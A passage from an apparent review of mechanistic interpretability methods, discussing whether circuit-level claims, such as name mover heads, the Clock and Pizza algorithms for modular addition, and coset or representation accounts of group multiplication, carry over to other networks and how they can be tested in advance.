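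Bushnaq and colleagues report that the pieces they found in attention layers usually span several heads. For example, one pair of pieces detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". If this holds in other models, claims that assign each role to a single head, as in the indirect-object circuit, may divide the mechanism incorrectly.

Their method trains the pieces and the function that estimates their importance, but leaves the original weights unchanged. An extra term holds whatever the pieces miss, so the pieces and this term together add up to the original network. The conclusions can therefore apply to an ordinary trained model. But the pieces are learned, so a claim about them needs the same checks as one about autoencoder features.

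Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to edit the model by hand, changing the part involved in predicting emotions, which they present as a proof of concept. An edit like this could serve as a frozen test if the researcher stated beforehand which predictions it would change, by how much, and which it would leave unchanged.

### Training networks with fewer weights to read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero, which leaves far fewer connections to explain. They looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of a set of simple tasks, both in these sparse networks and in ordinary, dense networks that predicted text about equally well. The circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller on average. Removing a circuit from a sparse network severely damaged performance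 on the task, so the rest of the network could not adequately replace the circuit.

This method retrains the entire network, so its circuits describe the new network rather than the dense one used for comparison. The two networks may predict text equally well by different mechanisms. A circuit found in a sparse transformer is therefore at most a hypothesis about how GPT-2 small picks the indirect object, and it still has to be tested on GPT-2 small.

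Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense networks with what they call bridges. They train a sparse network alongside linear maps that translate activations between it and an existing dense network. The training aims for good text prediction even when some layers come from one network and some from the other. A bridge could let a researcher find a mechanism in the sparse network, translate it, and predict the effect of an intervention on the dense one. But the bridge is also trained, and good text prediction overall doesn't show that it translates a particular mechanism correctly, so the researcher would still have to test the predicted effect on the dense network.

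A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examines whether single weights in these networks can be explained on their own. It studies a sparse model trained on computer code, a matched pair of models (one sparse, one dense) trained on simple stories, and, for comparison, Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this isn't true of dense models, where the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

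## Testing a claim on networks it was not found in

Gross and colleagues could apply one description of an attention head to 151 networks because each of those networks had only one head. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and any of them may have nothing in common with the head in the same position in another network. To test a claim about a head on a second network, a researcher therefore has to identify the corresponding head by something other than its position.

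### A role and a rule in place of an address

The two-unit XOR networks show what can stay fixed. Swapping the units of the counting network makes "unit 2 detects 'both on'" false without changing the mechanism. A claim with two parts survives the swap:

- Matching rule: take the hidden unit that is above zero for the input 1, 1 and zero for the other three inputs.
- Prediction: setting that unit to zero raises the output for 1, 1 from 0 to 2 and leaves the other outputs unchanged.

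The rule picks out unit 2 in the original network and unit 1 in the swapped one. It also works after rescaling, because it depends only on whether an activation is above zero. In the difference network, neither unit satisfies it.

That failure refutes the claim that every network that computes XOR has a "both on" unit. The claim that the counting network has one is still true, because it is only about that network.

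A claim about a kind of network should state which architectures, tasks and training methods it covers, and what share of those networks have the mechanism. One exception refutes a claim about all of them, but not a claim about most. The claimed share also determines how many networks to test. If two thirds of networks have a mechanism, four networks trained from new seeds will all have it about 20% of the time. To support a claim of "more than 90%", a researcher needs to find the mechanism in 29 networks in a row, because a true share of 90% or less would produce that result less than 5% of the time.

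### A matching rule for name movers

Suppose someone claims that a family of language models chooses the indirect object with name mover heads, as GPT-2 small does. Before looking inside a new model, the researcher could write down a plan like this:

1. Consider every attention head in the model.
2. Measure the heads on 500 sentences that will not appear in the test.
3. Keep a head if it gives the right name at least 30% of its attention at the end of the sentence, and if its output weights put an attended name among the five highest logits at least 90% of the time.
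4. Keep all the heads that qualify. If none does, the claim fails for this model.
5. Predict that patching the direct route from these heads to the output, using sentences with other names, will remove at least half of the logit difference.

The researcher can choose these numbers on GPT-2 small and a few other models, which then count as discovery data. The rule selects heads by their attention and weights, while the prediction is about an intervention. If the rule had selected the heads with the largest effect on the logit difference, the prediction would almost certainly have succeeded.

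Searching freely for the best match reintroduces tuning, because a head can match by chance. If each head that isn't a name mover has an independent 1% chance of looking like one, a search of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small will find at least one false match 76% of the time. In GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, the figure is 98%. A claim that *some* head plays the role is therefore easier to confirm in networks with more heads, even if it is false.

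A rule can also miss a mechanism that is present. For example, a head might copy a name in a form that affects the logits only after a later layer converts it, and the check on output weights would then reject the head. Researchers can estimate how often a rule makes this mistake by testing it on networks with planted name movers.

### The clock and the pizza

The longest-running dispute over whether a mechanism carries over to other networks concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that had learned such sums. Networks trained on this task often memorise the training examples first and only much later start to answer new ones correctly, a pattern called "grokking".

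Nanda and colleagues claimed that their networks turn addition into rotation. To add *a* and *b* modulo *n*, the network represents *a* by the cosine and sine of 2π*ka*/*n*, which give a point on a circle, and does the same for *b*. The whole number *k* is a frequency. The network then computes the cosine and sine for *a* + *b*, and gives each possible answer *c* a logit proportional to

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*).

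This value is largest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer. One frequency may not separate the answers well. With *n* = 113 and *k* = 1, the number next to the right answer gets 0.998. With *k* = 40, the same number gets −0.61, so adding up several frequencies makes the right answer stand out. Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in their networks and supported the account with ablations.

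In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza. Both represent each number as a point on a circle. The Clock adds the two angles, whereas the Pizza averages the two points. Modulo 12, the numbers 8 and 6 are at 240° and 180°, so their average lies in the direction of 210°, 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge. 7 and 7 have the same sum, and their average lies in the same direction but on the edge. For 8 and 2, which are on opposite sides, the average is the centre, which carries no information about the sum.

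This difference can be tested by comparing logits. Under the Clock, all pairs with the same sum should produce the same logits. Under the Pizza, the right answer's logit should shrink as the two points move apart, and a network needs several frequencies to cover the pairs that one handles badly. Accuracy alone would not distinguish the algorithms, because both can give the right answer every time.

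Zhong and colleagues found that networks with a structure similar to Nanda's tended to use the Pizza algorithm, often in several imperfect copies at once. When they varied the network's width or attention strength, it switched abruptly between the Pizza and the Clock. Their results refute the broad claim that transformers trained on modular addition use the Clock, but don't contradict Nanda and colleagues' account of their own networks. A corrected claim would have to specify the width and the type of attention.

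### From addition to other groups

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the Fourier account to a much larger family of tasks. A group is, roughly, a set with a way to combine any two elements into another and a way to undo each one. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 ways to shuffle five objects form another, called S5, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other.

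A representation assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined element. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use representations in three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for the inputs *a* and *b*.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for the combined element *ab*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, multiply by the matrix that undoes *c*, and use the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) as the logit.

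If *c* is correct, multiplying by the inverse of its matrix gives the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and a rotation by *θ* has trace 2 cos *θ*. The Clock is therefore a special case, and each of its frequencies is a separate representation.

A group has several representations, and a network may use any of them, so Chughtai and colleagues needed a rule for identifying which ones a given network used. They called a representation "key" for a network if the traces it predicts correlated above 0.005 with the network's logits. In their main S5 network, two representations qualified, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.77. Together, the two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits.

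Chughtai and colleagues then applied the same analysis to networks trained on seven groups, using two architectures and four seeds for each combination of group and architecture, and found signs of the three steps throughout. In 50 more networks trained on S5, both the number of key representations and the representations themselves varied. The researchers call this weak universality, meaning that the general algorithm recurs but its specific parts do not. They say that interpreting one network is not enough to understand how others behave.

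The second step had the weakest support. In the larger group of neurons in the main network, the matrix for *ab* accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, while the separate matrices for *a* and *b* accounted for 76.7%. Removing the *ab* part did raise the error from almost nothing to well above that of random guessing, so the network depends on it. But Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how neurons that only add up their inputs and set negative values to zero could multiply matrices.

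### A rival account of the same networks

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the S5 experiment with the same architecture but found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the simplest representation, whose matrices are just the numbers 1 and −1. They proposed instead that the neurons sort shuffles into blocks called cosets.

One of these blocks contains all the shuffles that move the last object to first place. In Stander and colleagues' account, a neuron can detect whether the combined shuffle belongs to this block without computing the whole shuffle. The first shuffle adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron's input, depending on whether it moves the last object to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether it moves the object in place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to first place. The two contributions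 add up to zero if and only if these two places are the same, which means the combined shuffle moves the last object to first place.

If the total is above zero, the neuron is active, and the last object cannot have ended up in first place. The neuron is inactive when the total is negative, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of object and place hold is enough to identify any shuffle of five objects.

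Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the groups of shuffles of five and six objects. Each subgroup, a smaller group inside the main one, divides the main group into cosets, and S5 has 156 subgroups. For each neuron, the researchers searched every subgroup for the one whose cosets best fitted the neuron's values. They scored the fit by dividing the sum of the variances within the cosets by the neuron's total variance. More than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, and most of those scored below a millionth.

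Because this search chooses the best match for each neuron after looking at it, mediocre scores would be weak evidence. Luck can't explain scores near zero, though, since a neuron with random values would score about 6 on a subgroup with six cosets. The search must exclude the subgroup that contains only the shuffle that changes nothing, because each of its cosets has a single member and every neuron would get a perfect score.

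Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues had reported and the one that Stander and colleagues had reported in all the S5 networks they examined. Testing more seeds could not have settled the dispute, because each pattern appeared in new networks even though neither fully explained the mechanism.

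### Interventions that any account would pass

Stander and colleagues had also intervened on their networks, and the results matched their predictions. Swapping the left and right inputs' embeddings destroyed performance, as did reversing the sign of one side, but reversing both signs did not hurt performance. Replacing the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, with an absolute value lowered the error, a result they argued the matrix account would not predict.

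Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 has no subgroups other than itself and the one that contains only zero. The coset account therefore cannot apply to these networks, so they serve as a null model for it.

| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
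| Swap left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the left sign only | 0% | 0% |
| Use the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention had the same kind of effect in both columns, and the absolute value lowered the error in both. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them gave it little support, because networks without cosets pass them too. In Mayo's terms, the test was not severe. Stander and colleagues could have found this out by running the null model first.

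### Combining the two accounts

Wu and colleagues proposed an explanation for both patterns. For S5, it starts with five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. One of the group's representations assigns each shuffle a 4 × 4 matrix that permutes these vectors. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of the vectors, and its input weights encode where a shuffle sends that pair, measured along one fixed direction.

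Since a vector can end up in only five positions, each side of the neuron takes at most five values, one for each coset. The values also come from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues proved that any set of input weights with both properties must have this form. Their account also describes how the neurons work together. There must be at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of vectors, and these neurons must share the same fixed direction. The logit for an answer then depends only on how that answer differs from the right one.

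This explains something that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Two representations of S5 have 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learn one much more often than the other. The smallest suitable set for the common one has five vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the rarer one has ten vectors and needs 100. More generally, networks learn a representation more often when its smallest set is smaller. Wu and colleagues knew these frequencies in advance, but the set sizes come from the mathematics of the group and can't be adjusted to fit them.

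To verify a mechanistic account, researchers turned it into compact proofs, which guarantee a minimum accuracy, and applied the proofs to 100 networks trained on S5 from different seeds.

| Basis of the proof | Average accuracy proven |
|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% |
| Sets of vectors | 50.4% |
| Cosets alone | 0% |

The guaranteed accuracy averages 50.4% because the proof guarantees nearly perfect accuracy for roughly half of the networks and nothing for most of the others. The proof takes about a third as long as trying every input.

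The zero for cosets is weaker evidence than it seems. A high bound is strong evidence for an account, but a low bound may only mean that nobody has found a good proof. Wu and colleagues had to turn the rival coset account into a proof themselves, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. The coset account doesn't include the constant that the network adds to each logit, so they also trained networks without these constants, but the proof still guaranteed nothing.

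When Wu and colleagues examined the networks for which their proof failed, they found two common departures from the account. In some networks the fixed direction varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of vectors were missing. Excluding all networks with either departure leaves 55, with an average bound of 91.7%. However, the researchers narrowed the set of networks to these 55 after seeing where the proof failed. A frozen test would check new networks for the same two departures, predict which proofs will succeed, and only then run the proofs. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks.

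### One template for both algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. They extend the idea of cosets to groups with none of a useful size by using "approximate cosets", which are sets of numbers that a neuron treats similarly but not identically.

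To compare neurons with different frequencies, the researchers reorder each neuron's inputs by a rule that depends only on its frequency. For example, in addition modulo 7, the rule lists the inputs for a neuron with frequency 3 in steps of 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which is 1 modulo 7. In the resulting order of 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2, the neuron's values rise and fall once, exactly like those of a neuron with frequency 1. After this reordering, neurons from Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention look alike.

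In the proposed algorithm, each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and the network combines several frequencies to find the right one. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network picks its frequencies at random, then with probability at least *ρ* the right answer's logit beats every other by more than *δm*, where *m* is the number of frequencies, provided that

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1).

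For *n* = 113, *ρ* = 0.9 and *δ* = 0.1, this gives *m* > 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. Multiplying *n* by ten adds about two more. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of *n*, and the researchers found this pattern in networks trained on both prime and composite moduli.

The prediction is stated only for networks that learn their own embeddings or have more than one hidden layer. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use every available frequency, about *n*/2 of them. A few networks within this scope use a single frequency, but McCracken and colleagues found these only at the edge of the training settings they searched.

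A description this general fits more networks partly because it specifies less. The Clock and the Pizza still make different predictions about pairs with the same sum, and predicting how a particular network will respond to an intervention requires the more specific account. The shared template is better suited to predicting what an untrained network will learn.

### A blind prediction on 300 new networks

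Much of the work on groups was exploratory, and researchers revised their accounts as they examined more networks. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, ICML 2026) came closer to a frozen test. It proposes three stages, called Predict, Intervene and Validate.

The example is a claimed mechanism in Elman networks, a simple type of recurrent network. It involves dimensions of the hidden layer's activity that don't vary with the input. In the first stage, Bugaud derived a prediction from the mechanism and registered the criterion before generating the test data. On 300 new networks, the prediction ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 97% of the time (an AUROC of 0.97).

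At the threshold registered in advance, 97.8% of the networks it flagged were true positives, and it flagged 92.0% of all the positives. If 100 of the 300 networks had been positive, for example, it would have flagged 92 of them, with about two false alarms.

Bugaud tested 15 hypotheses, and 13 failed to reach their registered thresholds. These failures show that the thresholds could reject a hypothesis. With 15 attempts, the two successes could partly be luck, but luck is much less likely to explain the accuracy on 300 new networks.

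In the second stage, Bugaud altered the weights that the mechanism depends on, while controlling for other effects of the alteration, and the mechanism broke in all 393 cases. The third stage tested whether the claim still held at 12.5 times the original scale, with all settings frozen, and it did in all 160 cases. If the cases are independent, 160 successes without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.9%.

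The study shows that a claim about a population of networks can pass a test fixed in advance. But it covers one mechanism in one simple architecture, and a single author chose the mechanism, the thresholds and the networks. Elman networks also take so little compute to train that researchers can train hundreds of them. Few researchers could train 300 large language models from different seeds, so they usually have to test claims about such models on the few already released.

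### Heads and neurons in language models

Individual neurons in language models carry over poorly from one network to another. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds. For each neuron, the researchers found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. Choosing the best of thousands of candidates always produces some correlation, so they compared these matches with the ones they got after randomly rotating the neurons' activations. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had consistent counterparts. A claim about a specific neuron will therefore seldom hold in a model trained from a different seed, although the models may still share features that are spread over many neurons.

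Roles in a circuit seem to last longer than the particular heads that fill them. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Curt Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The abilities they studied, and the types of head that support them, appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Heads sometimes took over a role from others while the overall algorithm stayed the same. But successive checkpoints of one model share most of their training, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of models trained from new seeds.

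In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2024), Jack Merullo and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit on a larger network and on another task. They found a similar circuit in the larger network, GPT-2 medium. They then studied a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one. The circuits for the two tasks shared about 78% of their heads.

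The model's accuracy on the colour task was only 49.6%. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads in the middle layers to make the colour circuit work more like the indirect-object circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This improvement is better evidence that the two tasks use a similar procedure than the overlap between their circuits, which could have come from general-purpose heads that help with many tasks. However, the researchers chose the four heads after comparing the circuits. A frozen test would turn that choice into a rule for finding the matching heads, then apply the rule and the same adjustment to a model they had not examined.
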